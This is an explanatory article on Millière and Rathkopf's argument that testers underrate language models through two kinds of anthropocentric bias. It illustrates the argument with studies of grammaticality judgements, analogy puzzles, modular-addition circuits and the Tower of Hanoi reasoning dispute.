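# Millière and Rathkopf on anthropocentric bias in judging language models

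## The two biases and the distinction they rest on

Anthropocentric bias in evaluating large language models means judging a model by human standards without justification, and so missing competence that differs from our own. A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, is trained on an enormous body of human writing and produces text by predicting it. Researchers test these models much as psychologists test people, with puzzles, exam questions and grammar exercises, but disagree about what the scores mean. Millière and Rathkopf (2026) argue in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* that testers can underrate a model in two ways. Raphaël Millière is a philosopher at the University of Oxford, and Charles Rathkopf works at the Forschungszentrum Jülich, a German research centre.

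A model that gets a long multiplication wrong when it has to answer at once may get it right when it can write out intermediate steps, just as a student who fails at mental arithmetic may succeed with pen and paper. A tester who sees only the first answer may conclude that the model cannot multiply. A model may also add correctly, even with numbers that never came up in its training, but use a different procedure from the one people use. A critic may then conclude that it is not really adding.

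The tester who dismisses the multiplying model shows Type-I bias, which means overlooking that a model may fail a test for reasons other than lacking the competence being tested. Millière and Rathkopf call such a reason an auxiliary factor. The term covers extra demands built into a test, limits on how much processing the model may do, and interference between processes inside it. The critic of the adding model shows Type-II bias, which means treating a non-human way of succeeding as evidence that the model lacks the competence. They give its slogan as "All cognitive kinds are human cognitive kinds."

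Anthropomorphic bias is the opposite error of attributing human qualities to a model without justification, as when a user mistakes a model's fluent expressions of sympathy for real concern. The same researcher can commit both errors, since each is a failure to justify using a human standard, and avoiding one does not prevent the other.

### What a language model does

A language model takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for each token that could come next. The sequence begins with the prompt, which is the user's question or instruction. The program picks a next token based on those probabilities, adds it to the sequence and repeats the process until the answer is complete.

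The same computation yields a probability for any whole string of text, including one that the model would never write of its own accord:

P(w₁, w₂, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

Each factor is the probability of one token given all the tokens before it. Because the products become extremely small, researchers usually add the logarithms instead. A tester can compare the probabilities of "The keys are on the table" and "The keys is on the table" without asking the model anything. A higher probability for the first is some evidence that the model tracks agreement between subject and verb. Asking the model which sentence is better English and marking its reply is a different test, and the two can give different results.

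Many models also write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before the final answer. Each token of this text becomes part of the input for the next one, so writing out the steps gives the model more computation and somewhere to keep partial results. A circuit is a set of components inside the network that carries out an identifiable piece of the computation, such as adding two numbers. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who explain a model's behaviour by finding the internal computations that cause it, look for circuits to learn how a model reached an answer as well as whether the answer was right.

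### Competence and performance

Both biases rest on a distinction between what a system does on a test and what it is able to do. Noam Chomsky drew this distinction for speakers of a language in *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), and the psychologist Chaz Firestone applied it to machines in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020). Traditionally, competence is the knowledge that underlies a capacity, and performance is the use of that knowledge in behaviour. A native speaker of English who blurts out "I swimmed yesterday" still knows how to conjugate the verb. One who gets lost in a sentence with several nested clauses still knows the grammar but has run out of working memory. An English speaker who understands nothing of a conversation in Mandarin, however, lacks the relevant knowledge. The difficulty is in telling a lack of knowledge from a failure to use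 it.

Developmental and comparative psychologists separate competence from performance by changing the test. Babies drop their toys, which might suggest that they don't know unsupported objects fall, but they also have poor control of their hands. Firestone reports that infants stare measurably longer at objects that appear to float in mid-air than at objects resting on a surface. A new test can also fail to reveal a competence. Chimpanzees who grow up among English speakers never speak, perhaps only because they have the wrong vocal tract, so researchers raised a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky in a human family and taught him American Sign Language. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never the syntax, which made it safer to conclude that the competence was missing.

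Firestone wanted the same "species-fair" comparisons for machines, and found both outcomes there too, mainly in image recognition. Some networks confidently classified patterns of visual noise as a crossword puzzle. This error is less bizarre than it looks, because the networks had to choose from a fixed list of labels and could not answer that the image was meaningless. When Zhou and Firestone restricted people to labels from the same list, their choices agreed with the network's more often than chance would predict. By contrast, Kim and colleagues trained nine networks to judge whether two shapes were the same or different, and all nine stayed at or near chance on a task that people find trivial. Firestone took this to be a deep difference, because no mismatch in the testing conditions seemed to explain it.

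Millière and Rathkopf illustrate the distinction between performance and competence with two students. One cheats and gets a good mark without knowing the material, while the other knows the material but panics and fails. Psychologists call this a double dissociation, because performance and competence can each occur without the other. A good or bad score is therefore not enough by itself to show whether someone is competent.

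The traditional definition treats competence as internal knowledge, so one could object that calling a language model competent humanises it, because only people have knowledge in the proper sense. Millière and Rathkopf avoid this problem by defining competence without reference to knowledge. They define performance as how closely a system's behaviour on a task meets the standard of success for that task, and competence as the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under fair testing conditions. Neither definition requires the system to understand anything or to resemble a person internally.

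Millière and Rathkopf wrote "ideal conditions" in the preprint (2024, revised 2025) and changed this to "fair conditions" in the journal version. Taken literally, ideal conditions would include a test whose correct answers happen to be words that the model tends to produce anyway, and a model could pass such a test without the relevant ability. A footnote in the journal version excludes this kind of luck. Fair conditions are now those in which the mechanisms for the core competence can operate without impediment from auxiliary factors. This is an improvement, but a tester has to decide what belongs to the competence before deciding whether the test was fair, and the parties to a dispute may disagree about what belongs to it.

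### The charge of asymmetry

Psychologists who study people recognise that someone can perform well without competence, or badly despite having it. Millière and Rathkopf claim that researchers who study language models consider only the first possibility. When a model does well, these researchers ask whether it has memorised the answers or found a shortcut, but when it does badly, they take the failure at face value. On this account, they draw inferences about competence "in only one direction", from bad performance to lack of competence. Millière and Rathkopf suspect a respectable motive, the wish to restrain anthropomorphism, and cite as an example a 2022 essay in which the linguist Emily Bender asked readers to resist the urge to be impressed. They do not support their claim about researchers with a survey of the literature.

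It is too strong as a description of the whole field. Claims of ability based on high scores are common, and Millière and Rathkopf discuss one themselves. In 2023 Webb, Holyoak and Lu reported that language models match or surpass average human performance on several kinds of analogy problem, and presented this as the emergence of analogical reasoning. Firestone had observed three years earlier that people often describe machines as humanlike when the machines' behaviour resembles human performance. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, criticises evaluators for giving AI systems IQ tests, college entrance exams and medical licensing exams. She argues that such tests may measure human ability well enough but rest on assumptions that fail for a system that can memorise answers or exploit shortcuts.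 Her criticism implies that some people read high scores as signs of ability.

In the preprint, Millière and Rathkopf claimed that researchers apply the distinction "almost exclusively" to cast doubt on successes. In the journal version they wrote "only", which is harder to defend. The two biases do not depend on this claim, however, because an inference from a failed test can be hasty even if other people in the field overpraise successes.

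In *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?* (2021), the philosopher Cameron Buckner argued that AI researchers comparing humans with machines had applied very little of their scepticism to the humans. Buckner argued that this neglect encourages "anthropofabulation", the habit of measuring non-humans against an inflated picture of human ability. The precedent came from animal psychology, where researchers spent a century devising safeguards against false positives, in which an observer reads human thoughts into an animal, and only recently began to address false negatives. Some had compared children who sat on a familiar caregiver's lap with chimpanzees who faced strangers from behind Plexiglas, and had overlooked how much the setting might affect the results.

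The best-known of those safeguards is Morgan's Canon, a rule from the late nineteenth-century psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan. *Against Morgan's Canon*, by Fitzpatrick, describes the rule as forbidding us to explain an animal's action by a higher mental faculty if a lower one could account for it. In *Are we in anthropodenial?*, the primatologist Frans de Waal (1997) objected that this sort of caution is one-sided. He coined the word "anthropodenial" for the opposite fault, which is blindness to the humanlike characteristics of other animals or to our own animal-like characteristics. His example was Binti Jua, a gorilla at a Chicago zoo who picked up a three-year-old boy after he fell into the enclosure, cradled him and carried him to a doorway. Some scientists attributed this to confused maternal instinct, since people had raised Binti and taught her parental skills with a stuffed toy. De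 Waal pointed out that nobody would explain away a man's rescue of an injured dog by noting that he grew up near a kennel.

The objection to double standards carries over to language models. De Waal's positive case for sympathy in apes rests on common descent. If two closely related species act alike, their mental processes are probably alike too. A language model shares no ancestor with us, and its training on human text rewards it for producing humanlike sentences by whatever means work, so similar behaviour is weaker evidence of similar processes than it is in an ape. Millière and Rathkopf do not borrow the evolutionary argument. They take their motto, "the only prophylactic we need is empiricism", from Elliott Sober's *Comparative Psychology Meets Evolutionary Biology* (2005). Sober, a philosopher, thought that neither anthropomorphism nor its opposite called for a special rule.

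### How the paper and its terms changed

Millière and Rathkopf (2024) first presented the argument in *Anthropocentric Bias and the Possibility of Artificial Cognition*, at a July 2024 workshop on language models and cognition at ICML, a major machine-learning conference. They called the two biases Type-I and Type-II. In a June 2025 revision, they changed the paper's title and renamed Type-I bias "auxiliary oversight" and Type-II bias "mechanistic chauvinism". *Computational Linguistics* received the article that month, accepted it in August and published it in March 2026.

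Both the name and the definition of Type-I bias changed between versions. At first it was the tendency to assume that a model's failures on a test of some competence "always indicate" that the model lacks it, and the preprint kept this wording even after the biases had their new names. Few researchers would defend that assumption, since a student who knows the material can fail a test because of anxiety. In the journal version, the bias is the tendency to overlook the "persistent possibility" that auxiliary factors caused the failure. A tester can do that without holding any general view about failures, simply by not considering other causes, so the new definition describes a mistake that people plausibly make. It is also harder to apply. Testers cannot withhold judgement forever just because other causes remain possible after every control, and the definition does not specify how many they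 must rule out first.

The original labels, Type-I and Type-II bias, could be confused with the statistical terms Type I and Type II error. A Type I error is the rejection of a true null hypothesis, and a Type II error is the failure to reject a false one. In research on animal minds, the null hypothesis, or default assumption, is usually that the animal lacks the ability in question, so a Type I error means crediting the animal with an ability it lacks, and a Type II error means missing one it has. Type-I bias and Type-II bias both underrate the model, so neither corresponds to a Type I error.

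They don't exactly match Type II errors either. Andrews and Huss, in *Assumptions in animal cognition research*, point out that failing to reject the null hypothesis leaves the question open, whereas many sceptics about animal minds go on to assert that the ability is absent. Andrews and Huss call a false assertion of this kind a Type-IIA error and consider it much more serious than a failure to detect an ability. A tester who wrongly claims that a model cannot multiply, or that its correct sums are not really addition, makes this more serious error.

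## Type-I bias: how a model can fail a test of something it can do

A failed test is misleading when an auxiliary factor caused the failure. Millière and Rathkopf call part of a test an auxiliary demand if it lowers performance and is conceptually independent of the competence that the tester wants to measure. The need to write neatly is an auxiliary demand in a history exam if students lose marks for messy handwriting, because neatness is not part of knowing history.

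Millière and Rathkopf's example from animal research is the mirror test for self-recognition. Researchers put a red mark on an animal's body, place the animal in front of a mirror and watch whether it tries to remove the mark. An animal that ignores the mark may not recognise itself, or it may recognise itself and not care about the mark. The test works only if the animal wants the mark gone, which experimenters can easily take for granted because most people would. In the workshop version, Millière and Rathkopf compare this to explaining a forest fire. We blame the discarded cigarette and leave out the oxygen, because we expect oxygen to be there. Explanations of success on a test also leave out conditions that normally hold, and a subject can fail because one of them is missing.

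An auxiliary demand is different from difficulty. Hu and Frank (2024) explain the difference using arithmetic in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*. Larger numbers make an arithmetic test harder, but it still tests arithmetic. Turning the sums into word problems adds a demand for reading, even if the sums are no harder. Hu and Frank admit that their notion of a task demand is informal.

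Millière and Rathkopf also give a causal criterion for task demands that seem trivial to humans but may not be for a model. If the failure comes from parts of the system that contribute nothing to its normal successes, the demand is a real obstacle for that system. Researchers could in principle check this by examining the model's internals, but most of the evidence on task demands comes from changing the test.

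### Task demands

A model asked which of two sentences is better, "every child has studied" or "every child have studied", has to interpret the instruction and match its judgement to a numeral, 1 or 2. Comparing the probabilities the model assigns to the two sentences avoids these demands.

Hu and Frank ran both kinds of test on 13 open models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, the numbers that a network learns in training. They asked about each pair of sentences in both orders, so that a model that always answered "1" would get only half marks. The models generally did better when Hu and Frank compared probabilities than when they asked the direct question, and the gap tended to shrink as the models got larger. For grammar, the effect of size was only just statistically significant (p = 0.046). The gap stayed roughly the same across sizes in two of the five model families, Pythia and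 OLMo, whose models barely beat chance on the direct question at any size.

The pattern was clearer when models had to predict the last word of a passage. It also appeared in number puzzles, where Hu and Frank compared choosing an answer from a list with writing one out, but it was not significant for trick questions with a tempting wrong answer. Failing to answer a direct question is therefore the weakest evidence that a model lacks an ability when the model is small. The figures are outdated, because all 13 models come from early 2024 or earlier and had no extra training in following instructions.

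The choice between asking a model and comparing its probabilities is also central to a dispute about whether language models know grammar. Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023), in *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, tested two versions of GPT-3 and an early ChatGPT. They asked each model ten times whether each of 80 sentences was grammatically correct. Half the sentences were ungrammatical. The models were right 57% of the time on average, slightly better than guessing, and answered "yes" to about three-quarters of the questions. None beat chance on the ungrammatical sentences, and they often changed their answers when asked about the same sentence again. Dentella and colleagues argued that a system that had learned a grammatical rule would apply it consistently.

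Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024), in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, replied that this tested whether the models knew what "grammatically correct" means as well as whether they knew grammar. They paired each sentence with one that differed only in the relevant feature, and compared the probabilities the models gave the two. The models scored at or near the maximum on every construction except centre embedding, in which one clause sits in the middle of another. People got only 47.1% of the centre-embedded sentences right.

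The original experiment had also treated people and models differently. People had to press one of two keys, while models could write anything. When Hu and colleagues gave models the same instruction as the people, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 outperformed the people. The two GPT-3 versions stayed near chance, although the probabilities they assigned showed that they could tell the better sentence from the worse.

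In *Reply to Hu et al* (2024), Leivada, Günther and Dentella disagreed, objecting that people can judge a sentence without seeing it paired with another. They argued that if probability reveals grammaticality, a probability cut-off should separate good sentences from bad ones. The best cut-off they found classified only 58% to 60% of the sentences correctly, about the same as the original scores. They also criticized how Hu and colleagues marked answers to the new prompts. When one model replied "I will be meeting with John and Karen C", Hu and colleagues counted this as a correct answer because "C" stood for "correct".

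The complaint about marking is fair, but the missing cut-off is weak evidence. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, showed why a model that knows grammar would not have one. They wrote the probability of a sentence s as a sum over the messages m that it might express:

P(s) = Σ P(s | m, g) × P(g | m) × P(m)

Here g is 1 if the speaker expresses the message grammatically and 0 if they make an error, and the sum covers both cases. An ungrammatical sentence with a common message can therefore be more probable than a grammatical sentence with a rare one. "He went to the store herself" may be more probable than "Cordelia went to the store herself" because people write "he" far more often than "Cordelia". Comparing two sentences with nearly the same message removes most of this effect.

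As the theory predicts, single sentences separated poorly. On a scale where 0.5 means no separation and 1 means perfect separation, no measure based on probability exceeded 0.75, although the same models got about 80% of the matched pairs right. So the lack of a cut-off does not count against the models. Still, people can judge one sentence at a time, and comparing pairs cannot show that a model has anything like this ability.

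Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, looked for a representation of grammaticality inside 25 models. When a model reads a sentence, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. Li and Kim averaged the final layer's activations for grammatical sentences (μ₁) and for ungrammatical ones (μ₀), and took the difference, θ = μ₁ − μ₀. They classified a new sentence with activations x as grammatical if θ · x was greater than zero. This rule works on one sentence at a time, and it distinguished grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones across many constructions and, to some degree, across languages. Plausibility and other properties that correlate with grammaticality could not fully explain the result.

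Such a test shows that the information is present, but a model may not use everything it contains, as Millière (2024) warns in *Language Models as Models of Language*. The probability tests partly address this problem because they measure what the model predicts. Together, the two kinds of evidence make it likely that Dentella and colleagues found a real weakness in how models of 2022 and 2023 answered questions about grammar, but mistook it for a weakness in the models' grammar.

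A test that compares probabilities can still be unfair. In *Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans*, Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues (2021) tested whether four versions of GPT-2 gave a higher probability to the right form of the verb in sentences such as "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are red". Without "near the cabinet", the models made almost no errors on the inner verb, "holds". With those words, they fell below chance on it when "man" was singular and the nouns on either side were plural. They stayed above chance on the outer verb, "are". People had done better in an earlier experiment, and Lakretz and colleagues concluded that the models fell short in processing nested structure.

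Those people had received instructions, practice and feedback, but the models had seen no examples of the task. In *Can language models handle recursively nested grammatical structures?*, Andrew Lampinen (2024) gave the language model Chinchilla several example sentences before each test sentence. By Millière's account, Chinchilla then did better than people even in the hardest conditions. Chinchilla is much larger than GPT-2, but size probably doesn't fully explain the result, because the still larger GPT-3 had failed the same condition without examples.

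One could object that the examples taught Chinchilla the skill instead of revealing it, but the same objection applies to people. In Lampinen's reanalysis of the human data, people seem to have performed near chance the first few times they met the difficult structures, even after their training. If a few examples can teach the skill, the experiment may have taught it to the people too. Lampinen's result is strong evidence against the claimed difference between people and models, but weaker evidence that either had the ability beforehand.

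The wording of a question can also raise a model's score. In a false-belief test, a character puts an object somewhere, someone else moves it, and the subject must work out where the character thinks it is. In *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026) gave 192 versions of this test to 17 open models and compared the probabilities each model gave the two locations. In half the versions the character saw the move, so the right answer was the new location. Some questions used the word "thinks", as in "John thinks the wine is in the…", and others described an action, as in "John goes to get the wine from the…".

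"Thinks" helped the models when the character's belief was false and hurt them when it was true. The 13-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2 shows how large the effect could be:

| | Question with "thinks" | Question with an action |
|---|---|---|
| False belief | 94% correct | 54% correct |
| True belief | 19% correct | 90% correct |

Kouwenhoven and colleagues suggest that people mostly write "thinks" when a belief differs from the facts, and that the models therefore learned to expect a contrast. A tester who used only false beliefs would overrate this model with the word "thinks" and might underrate it with actions. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, cites the experiment to show that probabilities can reveal a competence when a model cannot answer in the required format. They may, but the table shows that a test based on probabilities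 also needs controls.

### Computational bottlenecks

A computational bottleneck is a limit on how much processing the model can do before it answers. Unlike a task demand, it adds no extra task. A language model has a fixed number of layers and runs through them once for each token, so it can perform only a limited number of operations in sequence per token. Merrill and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, showed that this prevents a model that has to answer at once from solving many sequential reasoning problems. Writing out steps helps because each extra token allows another run through the layers.

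But written steps also contain useful content, so an improvement could come from the content or from the extra processing. Pfau and colleagues (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, separated the two by replacing the steps with meaningless filler, such as a row of dots. Their task, 3SUM, is to decide whether any three numbers in a set add up to zero. Millière and Rathkopf report that the models reached perfect accuracy with the dots and did no better than baseline without them. The dots contain no information about the numbers, so the extra processing must have made the difference. Pfau and colleagues also found that models learn to use filler only with special training, so an ordinary chatbot would not necessarily improve by writing dots.

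Reasoning models, which are trained to write a long chain of thought before answering, let a tester vary the amount of processing. In *s1*, Muennighoff and colleagues (2025) lengthened a model's reasoning by adding the word "Wait" whenever it was about to stop. Its score on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 50% to 57%, or two more problems out of 30. Its earlier failure on those two problems did not prove that it lacked the ability to solve them. The model still failed 13 problems, and too little reasoning may not be the cause of those failures.

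Geiping and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, built a model that can do more processing without writing more text, by running the same block of layers repeatedly before it produces each token. The user chooses the number of repetitions, and more repetitions improved the model's scores on reasoning tests. Millière and Rathkopf ran the model on a sentence about someone who makes lamps by putting glow sticks in jars, and needs larger jars because the (blank) were too big. After a few repetitions, the model gave "jars" a higher probability than "glow sticks", but after more repetitions, "glow sticks" had the higher probability. The benchmark scores are better evidence than this single example that the extra processing helps.

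Comparing a chain of thought to pen and paper is less helpful when a test is about speed or mental arithmetic, because the limit on processing is then part of what the tester wants to measure.

### Mechanistic interference

Mechanistic interference occurs when one process inside a model suppresses the output of another that would solve the task. Millière and Rathkopf compare it to a bilingual child who does badly on a vocabulary test because words from the other language interfere. Their main evidence comes from small networks that learn modular addition, which works like adding hours on a 12-hour clock. Five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock, so 9 + 5 = 2.

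Nanda and colleagues (2022), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained a network to add numbers in this way on a "clock" with 113 hours. The network saw only some of the possible sums in training, and they tested it on the rest. When they examined its internal computations, they found that it had learned to treat numbers as angles. For a clock with P hours, the network turns each input a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/P and k is a whole number. It then combines the two inputs with the standard formulas for adding angles:

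cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

Finally, it gives every possible answer c a score:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

The score reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct answer, because the angle is then zero or a whole number of turns. Wrong answers that score close to 1 could cause mistakes, so the network adds up the scores for several values of k. The correct answer scores 1 for every k, while wrong answers score high for some values and low for others.

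The network first memorised the sums in its training data, so it answered those perfectly but did very poorly on new ones. The trigonometric circuit then formed gradually alongside the memorised answers, but the network's performance on new sums hardly changed. It suddenly started to get new sums right only in a later "cleanup" phase, when training removed the memorised answers. A tester who looked only at its answers just before the cleanup would have concluded that it had learned nothing general, although much of the general method was already in place.

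In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong and colleagues (2023) found that a fully trained network can run several circuits for modular addition at the same time. Millière and Rathkopf infer that a rougher method could lower the performance of a network that also contains a general one. They present this as a possibility, and it is less well supported than the effect of memorised answers.

Millière and Rathkopf also consider the objection that interference shows only that the model's competence is fragile. On this view, a student who knows the right method but usually blurts out a wrong answer from memory has a poor grasp of the subject. They reply that the competent circuit is separate from the process that interferes with it, and that researchers can isolate it. The modular addition experiment supports this reply. Nanda and colleagues filtered the network's output so that only the trigonometric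 part remained, and this filtered output began to improve well before the network as a whole did better on new sums.

This counters the claim that the network had no general method. It does not show that the whole network was competent before the cleanup, because the memorised answers were part of the network too. They were also answers to the sums the network was supposed to learn. That makes it harder to call them conceptually independent of addition than to call an animal's indifference to a red mark conceptually independent of self-recognition. Someone who has to rely on the network's answers could fairly call the network "fragile".

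It is also unclear how often interference explains the failures of large language models, which are far harder to analyze than a network that only adds. The false-belief experiment may be an example. Kouwenhoven and colleagues identified a direction in the activations of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model that corresponds to the word "thinks". When they subtracted it, the model did better on questions that used "thinks" about a true belief. An association with that word had apparently interfered with the model's answers, but they did not isolate a circuit that tracks beliefs the way Nanda and colleagues isolated one for addition.

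## When a failure counts against a model: two disputes over reasoning tests

Anyone can protect a claim of competence by blaming every failed test on something else. How much a failure should count depends on how often a competent system would fail the same test. Here is an invented example, with numbers that come from no study. A tester thinks it equally likely that a system has an ability or lacks it, and 95% of the systems that lack it fail the test. If only 5% of competent systems fail, the chance that a system is competent despite failing is:

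P(competent | failed) = (0.5 × 0.05) / (0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.95) = 0.05

Now suppose that some obstacle makes 60% of competent systems fail. The chance that the system is competent rises to 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.95), or about 39%. The failure still counts against the system, since the tester started at 50%, but much less. People who disagree about an auxiliary factor disagree about the failure rate among competent systems, and experiments can help settle that.

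### Letter-string analogies

In a letter-string analogy, the solver sees how one string of letters changes and makes the same change to another string. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter proposed these puzzles as a simplified setting for studying how people make analogies. When Webb, Holyoak and Lu tested GPT-3 on them in 2023, it scored higher than the average of 57 undergraduates on most types of problem. Critics suspected that the model relied on similar material in its training data. Hodel and West, and separately Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell, therefore shuffled the alphabet and gave the models the new order.

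| | Normal alphabet | Permuted alphabet |
|---|---|---|
| Order of letters | a b c d e f g … | x y l k w b f z t n … p d i c s e |
| Example | a b c d → a b c e | b f z t → b f z n |
| Problem | i j k l → ? | p d i c → ? |
| Expected answer | i j k m | p d i s |

The rule in both columns is to replace the last letter with the one that follows it. People did well with the new alphabets, but the GPT models did much worse.

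Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, replied that the obstacle was counting, because a solver has to convert each letter into its position in the list, which language models do badly. In the example, b f z t are letters 6, 7, 8 and 9, and letter 9 is replaced by letter 10. The same change turns 21, 22, 23, 24 into 21, 22, 23, 25, so the answer ends in s, the 25th letter. They tested a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code. GPT-4 did far worse than people when it didn't use code, but there was no significant difference when it did (P = 0.496).

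The two versions of GPT-4 differed in more than the ability to count, however. Webb and colleagues told the plain version to give only the answer, while the version with code could write as much as it liked and typically reasoned at length first. The version with code also ran with more randomness in its choice of words and was tested on 120 problems instead of 600. When it refused to answer, the experimenters generated new responses until it did. Written reasoning can improve a model's answers without any code, so counting may explain less of the gain than Webb and colleagues thought. Testing a version that could reason at length but not run code would have separated the two explanations. Even if the extra reasoning made the difference, the plain version's failures still had an auxiliary cause, a computational bottleneck.

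The code may also have done more than count. Webb and colleagues report that GPT-4 used it only to find the positions of letters. But in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Lewis and Mitchell (2024) say the code then computed the differences between positions and applied them to the new string. That would replace some of the pattern-finding that the puzzle is meant to test. They add that code helped less when the task was to sort a sequence or repair one.

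Lewis and Mitchell had checked whether the models understood the shuffled alphabets by asking which letter came next or before. GPT-4 always named the next letter correctly. It named the previous letter correctly 97% of the time when the shuffling had moved one of the letters, and always did otherwise. GPT-3.5 was right only 75% of the time on the same moved letters. GPT-4's failures therefore probably did not come from an inability to find neighbouring letters, although it may still have been unable to combine several such steps in one immediate answer.

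Their other experiment used digit matrices, which are grids of digits with one cell missing. Webb and colleagues had always left the bottom-right cell blank. When Lewis and Mitchell put the blank in a random position, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 0.810 to 0.477, while people's rose from 0.715 to 0.771. GPT-4 could say where the blank was, and replacing the digits with symbols barely affected its accuracy. Difficulty with counting letters cannot explain this drop. A defender of the model could suggest another obstacle, for example that GPT-4 can simply continue the text only when the last cell is blank. That may be true, but it needs its own test. Lewis and Mitchell told the models to give only the answer to each matrix, so this experiment did not measure how well GPT-4 did when it could reason before answering.

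They also deny that the letter puzzles require counting. A solver needs to know that n follows t and that s follows c, but not that c is the 24th letter. Hofstadter and Mitchell had said years earlier that arithmetical facts about letters should play no role in these puzzles.

Millière and Rathkopf disagree. They grant that people may not number the letters, but say that people still have to track how many steps to take forwards or backwards. This is easy for people because they can look back at the alphabet as often as they like. But this demand may not be auxiliary, since stepping through the alphabet is how a solver finds the relation between two strings, and so is arguably part of the analogy. GPT-4 also had the whole alphabet in its prompt.

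Research on the internal workings of models gives Webb's side some support. Yang and colleagues, including Webb, reported in 2025 that language models contain a three-stage circuit for abstract patterns. They used arbitrary words to test patterns such as ABA, in which the third word repeats the first. The first stage represents words by their role in the pattern, the second predicts which role comes next, and the third retrieves the word that fills that role.

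In *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, Wessel (2026) found this circuit in three smaller models, even when they had seen too few examples to answer reliably. One of them, Gemma 2-2B, completed ABA patterns correctly 17% of the time after one example and 99% of the time after ten. When Wessel copied the circuit's activations from a ten-example run into a one-example run, accuracy rose to 88%. Copying only the last stage's activations raised accuracy to 67%, so the earlier stages also contributed. On letter strings such as a b c → a b d, the circuit also grew more active with more examples.

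A model can therefore have a working mechanism for applying an abstract rule and still fail most of the time. But the copied activations came from a run with nine more examples, so the model had help that it lacked when it failed. The experiment also did not test whether counting was the obstacle in the shuffled alphabets.

The dispute is about old models, and GPT-4's failures are poor evidence about what current reasoning models can do. Donvito and Lieto (2026), in *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy*, found no systematic assessment of newer systems such as GPT 5.2 on analogy and metaphor.

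### "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025, researchers at Apple started a more public dispute, this time about models that do reason at length. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested these models on four puzzles that could be made larger without changing the rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks to another peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, or 255 for eight disks and 1,023 for ten. In River Crossing, actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with another agent unless their own agent is there. The other two involved swapping checkers and restacking blocks. The models had to list every move, and a program checked the list.

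Accuracy declined as the puzzles grew and then collapsed to nearly zero, which happened at around eight disks in the Tower of Hanoi. Near that point the models began to reason less, although they had plenty of their 64,000 tokens left. Giving them the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi did not help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had failed to develop general problem-solving abilities.

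Lawsen (2025) replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment written mostly by the language model Claude Opus. One objection was that the models had scored zero for failing to solve River Crossing with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three people, which is impossible. Shojaee and colleagues removed these items from a later version, but pointed out that most models had already failed with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves.

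Lawsen's other main objection was that the models ran out of tokens. In an early draft, Lawsen assumed that a model writes out the whole list of moves again at every step, which would use up 64,000 tokens at six or seven disks, close to where accuracy collapsed. Readers pointed out that models don't do this. If they write the list once, at about ten tokens per move, they have enough tokens for 12 or 13 disks. Lawsen then argued that models stop before they have to, citing one that broke off "to avoid making this too long".

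Shojaee and colleagues had a good answer to the claim that the models ran out of room. A solution that was only cut short should be correct up to the point where it stops, but with eight disks the first wrong move typically came at around move 40 of 255. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) also describes tests with up to eight disks in which no answer reached the 30,000-token limit.

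Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks. They did very well, though in too few trials for firm statistics. This suggests that they knew the method, but the puzzle is famous and such programs are probably in their training data. Shojaee and colleagues compared using tools on the puzzle to using software in an exam on integration by hand. The comparison is fair if the puzzle is meant to test carrying out steps. But someone who cannot list 255 moves without a mistake may still be able to reason, so failing the puzzle does not justify a conclusion about reasoning in general.

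Small errors alone could produce something like a collapse. If a model gets each move right with probability p, independently of the others, and never corrects itself, then:

P(whole solution correct) = p^(2ⁿ − 1)

A model with a constant chance of p = 0.99 of making each move correctly solves 73% of puzzles with five disks, 28% with seven, 8% with eight and almost none with ten. Shojaee and colleagues removed the randomness from DeepSeek-R1's choice of tokens, and its performance still collapsed. This does not rule out accumulating errors, because a model without randomness can still make mistakes. Their better evidence is that Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first error before move 50 with 12 disks but after move 100 with ten, which a constant error rate would not explain.

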